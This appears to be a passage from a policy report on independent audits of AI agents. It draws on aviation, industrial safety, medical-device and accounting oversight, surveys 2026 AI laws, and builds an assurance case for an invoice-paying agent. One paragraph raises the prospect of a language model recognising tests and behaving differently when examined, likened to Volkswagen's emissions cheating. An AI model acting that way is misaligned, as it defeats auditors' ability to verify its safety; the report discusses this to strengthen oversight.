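Democratic staff investigated for 18 months and wrote the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). According to their report, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91. The report also lists important information that Boeing's representatives knew and the FAA apparently did not:

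- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.
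- In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the two things that later brought the aircraft down. The concerns stayed inside Boeing.

The rules allowed some of this silence. Boeing had no duty to report the simulator result, for example. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Reading those assessments more carefully might not have helped. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes an FAA review's finding that an independent reviewer "would not have been able to fully understand how MCAS worked" from what Boeing had provided.

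Boeing's representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, requires the FAA to approve each representative, and penalises managers who interfere with them.

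This lesson applies almost unchanged to agents, because AI developers run most of the safety tests on their own systems. Suppose a tester at the software firm found that the invoice agent pays renumbered bills twice, and a manager decided it was too rare to matter. The auditor will probably never hear about it unless the contract requires the firm to disclose every failed test, including tests of abandoned versions. The auditor should also be able to talk to the testers without a manager present.

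### More independence for greater risk

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants follow the standard IEC 61508. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and demands a more independent assessor at the higher levels. For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a valve that closes in an emergency, the levels are:

| SIL | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Least independent assessor allowed |
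|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Another person |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Another person, or another department if the design is new or complex |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Another department, or another organisation if the design is new or complex |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Another organisation |

Matching the assessor to the risk makes sense for agents too. A colleague from another team could assess an agent that sorts emails, while one that pays suppliers needs an assessor from another organisation. But the standard lets a company's own specialists count as another organisation if they have separate management and resources, and AI developers could easily use this gap.

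The failure rates are much harder to transfer. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks by watching thousands of identical valves. Software doesn't wear out, and its failures usually come from design mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore controls software mainly by prescribing development methods, and it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. An auditor could try to measure an agent's failure rate directly, but showing that it meets even the lenient end of SIL 4 would take 30,000 clean runs of an unchanged agent. Setting a SIL for the gate that blocks unmatched payments is more realistic, since the gate is ordinary software that rarely changes.

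Even a justified safety integrity level (SIL) covers only accidental failures. In 2017, attackers planted malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, a type certified for SIL 3. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. Industrial engineers now use a separate family of standards, IEC 62443, to protect against attackers. An AI agent that reads email from strangers needs protection against both accidental failures and attacks.

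### The safety case that nobody read

A checklist can't cover hazards that its writers didn't foresee. Some British industries, including nuclear power, therefore require the operator to write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a particular system is safe enough for its intended use. Someone other than the operator then has to challenge that argument.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before the fire, and it should have identified this danger but didn't.

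Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40 percent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified". It did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much work remained, and the ministry's project team did not find out for itself. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Any of the three organisations could have found the problem by counting the hazards marked "open".

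Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter safety cases that focused on the main risks and were written largely by the people who use the aircraft.

Safety cases suit agents well, because each combination of model, prompt, tools and permissions has its own hazards. But the writer shouldn't use a good record to excuse a gap in the argument. "It has paid 50,000 invoices without a complaint" is the same sort of reasoning as "it has flown for 30 years", and it is weaker evidence if the agent has changed in the meantime. The manufacturer could also test whether its reviewer reads the case by removing the evidence for one important claim and seeing whether the reviewer objects.

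### Announced visits and the PIP implants

In the European Union, a private firm called a notified body checks most higher-risk medical devices before they go on sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired one, TÜV Rheinland, to check its breast implants. PIP showed the auditors documents for an approved medical gel but filled most of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

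According to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the implant maker PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's staff hid evidence of the fraud before the auditors came. The French regulator uncovered it in 2010 by inspecting the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

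The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to investigate only if they had evidence that a device might not comply, but a body that looks only at prepared documents will seldom find such evidence. The EU has since required notified bodies to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples of the product.

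Of the five practices, surprise checks are probably the easiest to apply to agents, because the auditor doesn't have to travel. On a day it chooses, the auditor could draw 50 payments from the bank statement and demand their traces within the hour. It could also compare a digest of the running configuration with a digest of the configuration it tested.

Business records would also help. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it bought far too little medical gel for the implants it sold. Similarly, if the software firm says that its agent runs on an audited model, the model developer's bills will show how many calls the firm paid for. A firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month but pays for only 500 calls is running something else. Davis and colleagues note that medical device makers already audit their own suppliers under a quality standard, ISO 13485, and a buyer of agents could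 ask for the same.

### Who inspects the auditors

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors read each firm's working papers for a selection of audits. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. The most serious finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence, whether or not the accounts were correct.

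The inspectors also assess each firm's quality control. Their criticisms of it stay confidential unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months. In September, the PCAOB (2026) expanded two reports to include criticisms that were not addressed in time.

The latest results cover parts of 780 audits by 143 firms, as reported by Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*. The figures are the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

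| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US "Big Four" | 20% | 8% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with over 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Unaffiliated US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Unaffiliated foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits they inspect because those audits look risky, so the 23 percent isn't an estimate for all audits. Results also vary a lot within the groups. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and Ernst & Young, but 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton, the next two firms in size. Inspectors found faults much more often in audits of brokerage firms, in 66 percent of those they examined, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged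 for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that the Big Four improved this much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 to 5 percent in one year, and he puts the probability of a drop that large by chance at 1 in 6,000. Meanwhile, the government had replaced most of the board. Canadian Accountant reports that the PCAOB also lost 9 percent of its budget and about 5 percent of its staff. Firms may challenge a draft report in private, and Kramer suspects that some persuaded the board to remove findings, though he admits this is speculation.

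The other rows of the table don't show whether audits got better or inspections got gentler. The deficiency rate also fell for small US firms, which have far less political influence than the Big Four. A generally softer regulator could explain that, but then the rate for foreign members of global networks should have fallen too, and it rose slightly. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right, just as a fall in flagged double payments could come from fewer double payments or from an update to the detector. The PCAOB could find out by giving its current inspectors some files from 2023, without the old findings, and counting how many deficiencies they report.

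Inspections can also fail when the firm knows in advance what will be inspected. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect and improved the working papers beforehand.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. Such a body could oversee audits of commercial agents fairly soon, since an inspector can check whether the auditor compared the invoice agent's payments with the bank statement. Overseeing audits of whether an advanced model might resist human control would be much harder, because there are no settled methods for those audits that an inspector could check against.

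### Flight recorders and accident investigation

An aircraft's flight recorder is the closest precedent for an agent's trace. *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues) proposes similar recorders for highly automated systems, and stresses that reading the recorder is only part of an investigation. Investigators also interview witnesses and examine physical evidence before they decide what happened and why.

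The first MAX crash shows why good records matter. The day before, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told them which switches would cut power to the system that MCAS was moving, and they landed safely. The captain noted several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. The next crew therefore didn't know what had worked, and they countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea. Investigators could later reconstruct both flights from the recorder, but the pilots had only the log. Companies should likewise read agents' traces after near misses, such as a payment that the gate blocked, as well as after accidents. Falco and colleagues cite good evidence that reporting near misses and acting on them improves safety.

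Recorders can lose evidence before investigators retrieve it. When a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound and recorded over the relevant part before anyone saved it. US law now requires 25 hours on new airliners. Similarly, if a software firm deletes an agent's traces after 30 days, they won't be available to investigate a complaint that a supplier makes after 60.

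An auditor can rerun the invoice agent with one fact changed, as in the test with the supplier Hartmann, and so find causes that a recording alone would not establish. This is a big advantage over air crash investigators, who cannot fly a crashed aircraft again with a different sensor. But engineers know how an aircraft responds to each control, while nobody can calculate how a sentence in a delivery note will affect a language model.

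Aviation also has public investigators who don't need the airline's permission. AI still has no equivalent, and better logs won't create one. METR and Redwood Research could examine the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave them access.

### Testing whether pilots understand automation

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. In 2016, it asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual, hours after its managers had approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Most pilots therefore had to respond within seconds to a system they had never heard of. Davis and colleagues name this lack of training and the poorly reviewed software change as the two integration failures behind the crashes.

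The FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again. But a company can influence even a simulator test. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that, during the aircraft's recertification, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

An auditor who tests finance clerks on the invoice agent's explanations should expect similar pressure. If the software firm tells the clerks to watch for repeated bills, they will catch more of them than they would in their normal work. The auditor should recruit and brief the clerks itself and keep the firm's staff out of the room. Training will also go out of date faster than it does for pilots, who can practise for years on the same type of aircraft, because the agent may make mistakes after an update that the training didn't cover.

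### Where agents are different

Constant change is the biggest obstacle to copying these regimes. An aircraft certificate covers a fixed design, and the manufacturer needs approval before making important changes. Regulators still find it difficult to decide which changes are important. The 737 MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA's guidance didn't deal adequately with new technology in old models. The OIG's recommendation to update the rule on design changes is still listed as open. An auditor would have to make the same judgement about the invoice agent far more often, because the software firm could change it every week.

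Frequent changes to AI agents also prevent anyone from building up a long safety record. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, while operating more than 10 million flights a year. That record is strong evidence of safety because the aircraft changed slowly. An AI agent may have run on four different models by the time it has handled a million invoices.

The shortage of auditors could take a long time to fix. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, 25 of them engineers and technical project managers, and AI has many more developers than aviation has makers of large aircraft. Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality. That will probably be hard, since even after decades of accounting standards, unaffiliated foreign firms had deficiencies in 58 percent of the audits the PCAOB inspected.

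The last difference is that an agent may behave differently when someone examines it. Ordinary products rarely do this, but Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to turn on their full pollution controls only when they detected an official emissions test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. Auditors can similarly sample an agent's real work. But investigators could find the code that Volkswagen's engineers had written to detect tests. A language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so there may be no such code for auditors to find.

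### Safety or paperwork

Brundage and colleagues argue for applying these regimes to AI because it gets less outside scrutiny than food, consumer products or company accounts. They also think the confidentiality problem can be solved, since companies already show secrets to financial auditors, product laboratories and potential buyers under strict terms. Falco and colleagues add that audits would give insurers the data they need to set prices. If an insurer charged the software firm less to cover a well-audited agent, the firm would have a reason to want a serious audit.

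The objection is that the industry would produce the documents without becoming safer. This has happened often enough to take seriously. Before the 737 MAX crashes, government auditors had already found that the FAA's reviews of its delegates often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors instead of safety problems. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, and the MAX passed that assessment. Audit rules for AI could easily make this problem worse. Falco and colleagues want rules that an auditor can answer with "compliant" or "non-compliant", which would make audits cheaper and more consistent. But it is far easier to check whether an agent keeps a log than whether the log would reveal a double payment, and a firm under commercial pressure will prefer the easier rule.

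Defenders of the older regimes can fairly reply that inquiries follow disasters, so the crashes that inspectors prevent go unrecorded. The safety record of US airlines is hard to explain if certification achieved nothing, although better training, maintenance and incident reporting surely deserve much of the credit. The experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat is better evidence because it had a comparison group, and it found that the reformed audits reduced pollution.

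The Nimrod and PIP cases also suggest that the remedy needn't be expensive, since somebody only had to read the reports or cut open an implant. A buyer can apply the same standard to an audit of the invoice agent by asking how many payments the auditor traced to the bank without the software firm's help. If the answer is none, the audit was only a review of documents.

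## What laws and standards require

As of December 2026, no AI law in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires third-party testing of the invoice agent. The legal duties apply mainly to systems that the EU classes as high-risk and to companies that train the most advanced models, and many of these duties haven't taken effect yet.

| Regime | Who is checked, and by whom | Against what | Properties or explanations | Status |
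|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, usually by themselves, sometimes by a notified body | The Act's rules on risk, logs, oversight and accuracy | Both, explanations only loosely | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU data protection law | Companies that make automated decisions about people, by a regulator or court after a complaint | The person's right to meaningful information | Explanations | In force |
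| Illinois law | Large developers of frontier models, by an outside auditor | The developer's own safety framework | Properties, indirectly | Audits from January 2028 |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies, by an external auditor or evaluator | The company's own controls | Properties, indirectly | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that wants a certificate, by a certification body | Rules for managing AI | Neither directly | Voluntary |
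| AIUC-1 | Companies that sell agents, by an outside auditor and testers | A list of safeguards, plus tests | Mainly properties | Voluntary |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include marking exams, scoring people's credit and screening job applicants.

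Suppose the software firm also sells an agent that screens job applicants. The agent must record events automatically, and both the software firm and the employer must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act's article on logging doesn't mention hash chains or outside witnesses, so a log that the software firm could edit would probably comply. People must also be able to oversee the agent, which includes interpreting its output, overriding it and staying aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, but the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

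The software firm must carry out a conformity assessment before it sells the agent. For job screening and every other Annex III use except biometrics, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration. A notified body, like the one that checked PIP's factory, takes part in assessing some biometric systems and products whose own rules require it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. If an agent changes every week, someone will have to decide which change is significant, a judgment the FAA found difficult with aircraft.

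The Omnibus also confirms that a manufacturer putting high-risk AI into a product can still rely on published standards instead of a notified body where the product's own rules allow it. A new list of the kinds of AI that a notified body may apply to assess mentions agents, in a residual category for "other emerging AI technologies". But notified bodies cover only regulated products and biometrics, so they will seldom assess an agent that does office work.

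A provider can also avoid most of the duties by judging that its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use is on the list. It then only has to document that judgement and register the system. A national authority can ask to see the reasoning, but the provider doesn't need its approval first.

Providers of high-risk systems must also keep a plan for monitoring them in use after the sale, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template. Public authorities can investigate, but they usually do so only after somebody suspects a problem. The Act covers many of the right subjects but leaves most of the testing to the company that wants to sell the system.

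### A right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system has to provide them. The right covers Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure. It applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

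It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A rejected job applicant could cite Article 86 today, but the employer could reply that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk yet, and would probably win.

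The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case arose when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet.

The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

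This test is close to the definition of an adequate explanation used in earlier sections. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible reason that isn't the real one, and the rest of the test depends on whether the person can use the explanation. The court suggests giving a counterfactual, which an auditor could test by rerunning the system.

A person who receives such an explanation still can't check it alone, as the bouncer problem shows. The ruling helps a little, because a company that pleads trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. The regulator or court may therefore see the real decision rule, but only after a person complains. Neither law requires anyone to test a sample of explanations in advance, as an auditor would.

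### Developers of the largest models

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, or about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered, and up to $3 million for later ones.

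The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own published safety framework for catastrophic risks. A developer that promises little will therefore find the audit easy to pass, though anyone can read the framework and criticize it as weak.

The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to an overview of the law by the software distributor Carahsoft. But the developer still hires the auditor, who has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. Such an auditor would score a 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The state will at least be able to compare the audit with developers' reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

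Comparable laws in California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage risks, without independent verification, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. Some states have started with the auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by a group that campaigns for such laws, describes three measures enacted in 2026:

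- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for organisations that verify AI.
- California's AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 tells a legislative commission to recommend how the state could license auditors.

This order makes some sense, since Illinois will need qualified auditors by 2028. But registering auditors doesn't oblige anyone to hire them.

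The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter for years because there are so few qualified evaluators.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, brings in an independent external auditor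 or evaluator to assess the controls, and has an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

The Accord includes a commitment that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways. This commitment resembles a critical property, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and neither does the rest of the Accord, which Trump called morally binding.

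In December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor could therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

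Companies can also interpret "auditor or evaluator" broadly. An evaluator who runs a set of tests and reports the scores might satisfy the pledge without looking at logs or interviewing staff. Anthropic and OpenAI might count the outside evaluators they have already given access.

The most detailed criticism comes from people who sell audits. Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

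The critics' complaint looks right, although both would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. The Accord has one page of text and one of signatures, and it includes nothing like Gujarat's random assignment or back-checks. Desai's proposals include disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality review, but an auditor could meet them all and still depend on the client for next year's contract.

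Rules about auditors also can't settle how to assess an AI system. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls this an open technical and policy challenge. That may be one reason Illinois and the Accord both have auditors check a company's own procedures.

### Certifying a company or testing its agent

The UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025 that aims to build the profession but doesn't require anyone to have an audit. It starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework that could later lead to certifying or registering individual auditors. The government also promised £11 million for research on new assurance methods. It estimated that the country already had 524 firms selling AI assurance, so the more immediate problem was telling good firms from bad.

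International standards bodies have gone further in saying who may issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to the firms that certify organisations against that standard. It adds to the general rules for certification bodies by specifying what their auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit.

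A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 applies to the organisation rather than to its agent. An auditor might ask the software firm whether it tests each new version for double payments and review the test records, without looking at any invoices. If the firm tests only for repeated invoice numbers, and does so every time, it could pass the audit even though its agent pays the same bill twice, as invoices 4471 and 4471-A.

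Such a certificate can still be useful. Test results go out of date when the agent changes, but a company with a good procedure for handling changes will probably still have that procedure next month. The certificate therefore gives a buyer some reason to expect that the company will test the next version, though not that the version will pass.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to testing behaviour. Its 2025 version required companies to restrict unsafe tool calls and have outsiders test those restrictions. Desai describes a newer offering that combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants report on a service company's controls in areas such as security. The combined offering includes quarterly technical tests of the agent.

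Quarterly testing is a big improvement on an annual certificate, but a firm that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions for each one tested. AIUC also offers insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to want tests that predict losses, and perhaps a reason to want many agents to pass. A buyer should ask for the test results as well as the certificate, and check whether any test resembled the buyer's own work. A general test of unsafe tool calls might never include a renumbered bill. Neither AIUC-1 nor IEEE 7001 calls for the kind of experiment that exposed the false explanation of the Hartmann payment.

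### One agent, two buyers

Suppose two manufacturers, one in Germany and one in Illinois, use the same invoice agent. Each handles 10,000 invoices a month, and the Illinois company is large and listed on a stock exchange.

| Duty | Manufacturer in Germany | Manufacturer in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| EU conformity assessment | No, because matching invoices isn't an Annex III use | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | No, for the same reason | No |
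| Explanation under the GDPR | Possibly, if the supplier is a sole trader | Not for its local suppliers |
| Illinois audit | No | No, because neither it nor the software firm trains frontier models |
| Audit under the Accord | No | No |
| Audit of the company's accounts | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 | Only if a contract requires it | Only if a contract requires it |

Moving the software firm to another country wouldn't change the German column. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. Adding a tool that ranked clerks by how many of the agent's errors they caught could change it, because the tool would monitor workers' performance, which is on the Annex III list. From December 2027, the tool would need logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment, but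 the part of the agent that sends the money would not.

Brandt, the supplier whose invoice for 120 boxes the agent wrongly flagged, has no right to an explanation if it is a company, because the GDPR protects only people. If Brandt is a sole trader, the right covers only decisions made without real human involvement, and here a clerk can release the invoice. But the Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that uses it relies on it heavily. The agent's flag might also count as one if the clerk confirms nearly every flag without checking, provided that the unpaid bill affects Brandt seriously enough. The manufacturer would then have to give the real reason for the flag, for instance that the agent would have paid if it had found a receipt for all 120 boxes.

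Illinois may well require the company that trained the underlying model to be audited from 2028, and that company may have signed the Accord. That offers neither manufacturer much reassurance, because an audit of a framework for catastrophic risks won't show whether the model can recognise two bills for the same delivery.

The ordinary audit of a company's accounts is the only compulsory outside audit that covers any of the invoice agent's work. EU law requires one for medium and large companies, and US law requires one for listed companies. In larger listed companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the internal controls behind the accounts, including controls over payments. The auditor might therefore test the gate or trace some payments to the bank. But the audit is meant to find errors large enough to mislead investors, and a few extra payments of €6,400 would be far too small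 to do that in a company of this size. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether the agent's explanations are true.

Both manufacturers will therefore get an audit of the agent itself only if they ask for one, and the best time to ask is before they sign the contract. Each could make the purchase conditional on access to the traces and on an auditor that the software firm doesn't choose. A small buyer may not have the bargaining power to insist on these terms. But several customers of the same software firm could share one audit, as long as the auditor also checks the prompts, tools and permissions that differ between them.

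## Combining the findings into an audit opinion

Suppose the software firm has repaired the faults the auditor found, and the auditor has tested the new version of the invoice agent. The auditor now has a proof about the gate, 300 clean runs, experiments on the agent's reasons and a study of how many errors clerks catch. The manufacturer mainly wants to know whether to let the agent pay suppliers, and no single one of these results is enough to decide that.

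### An assurance case for the invoice agent

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as what establishes facts, and an argument as the explanation of why those facts support the claim. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) notes that the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 also calls for explicit assumptions. The Nimrod safety case was an assurance case that failed because nobody checked it.

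The top claim should be narrow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) wants it to name the system and model versions, the tasks, the tools, who has authority over what, and how much risk is acceptable. For the invoice agent, it could be that version 4.2, with its current model, prompt, tools and gate, can pay invoices of up to €10,000 if a clerk approves each payment, and that no more than five double payments a month will get past both of them. The manufacturer chose the figure of five. Two claims about properties and two about explanations support the top claim:

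| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property: the agent pays only matched invoices | Every payment goes through the gate, which blocks mismatches | Proof of the gate's code; inspection of permissions | The company's records are true |
| Property: the agent pays twice on at most 1 percent of invoices | A higher rate would probably have shown up in testing | 300 clean runs on randomly drawn invoices | The agent behaves the same in tests and at work |
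| Explanation: the agent's stated reasons are its real ones | Changing a stated reason changes the action, and changing other things doesn't | Repeated runs on edited invoices | The sampled invoices are typical |
| Explanation: clerks catch at least 60 percent of errors | They did so in a realistic, randomised study | The study's results | Clerks are as careful at work as in the study |

The UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute already recommend setting out AI explanations as claims, arguments and evidence, according to *DEMM-Bench* (2026).

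All four claims have to be true, so the doubts about them add up. If the auditor is 95 percent sure of each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, about 81 percent. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. To be 95 percent sure of the fragment, they needed to be 99.3 percent sure of every part, which they expect to be very hard when the parts are judgements about the future. They think the exercise is still worth doing because it improves the case. They also want people outside the company to look for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false. In the invoice case, for example, a challenger might ask what happens when a supplier rewords a bill.

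A case can look complete only because nobody listed the missing claims. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) therefore uses a ledger that marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Huang tried it on 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a phone company. The benchmark's scoring marked 231 runs as failures. Adding a rule checker, a check on the agent's reasons and an early-warning monitor raised the number of flagged runs to 407. No method found anything wrong in the other 49, but Huang doesn't count them as compliant, because each method checks only for its own kind of fault.

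The ledger also records which system each piece of evidence came from. The phone agent broke a rule against restoring lines with expired contracts in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. A gate would have blocked all 30, so Huang marks the rule as established for an agent with the gate and unmet for the agent without it. Results for the other rules don't carry over to the gated agent, since nobody has seen what it does after the gate refuses an action. Similarly, if the software firm tested the invoice agent before installing the gate, those runs can't support a claim about the agent that now pays suppliers.

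### How many violations get past both checks

When a person reviews each action, the two branches of the case combine in a simple way:

violations that get through = N × v × m

Here N is the number of actions, v is the share that violate the property, and m is the share of violations the reviewer misses. With 10,000 invoices a month, the 1 percent limit from the clean runs, and a clerk who misses 40 percent of violations, up to 40 double payments a month could get through. The top claim allows only five, so the evidence doesn't support it, even though the agent made no mistakes in testing and the clerk catches most errors.

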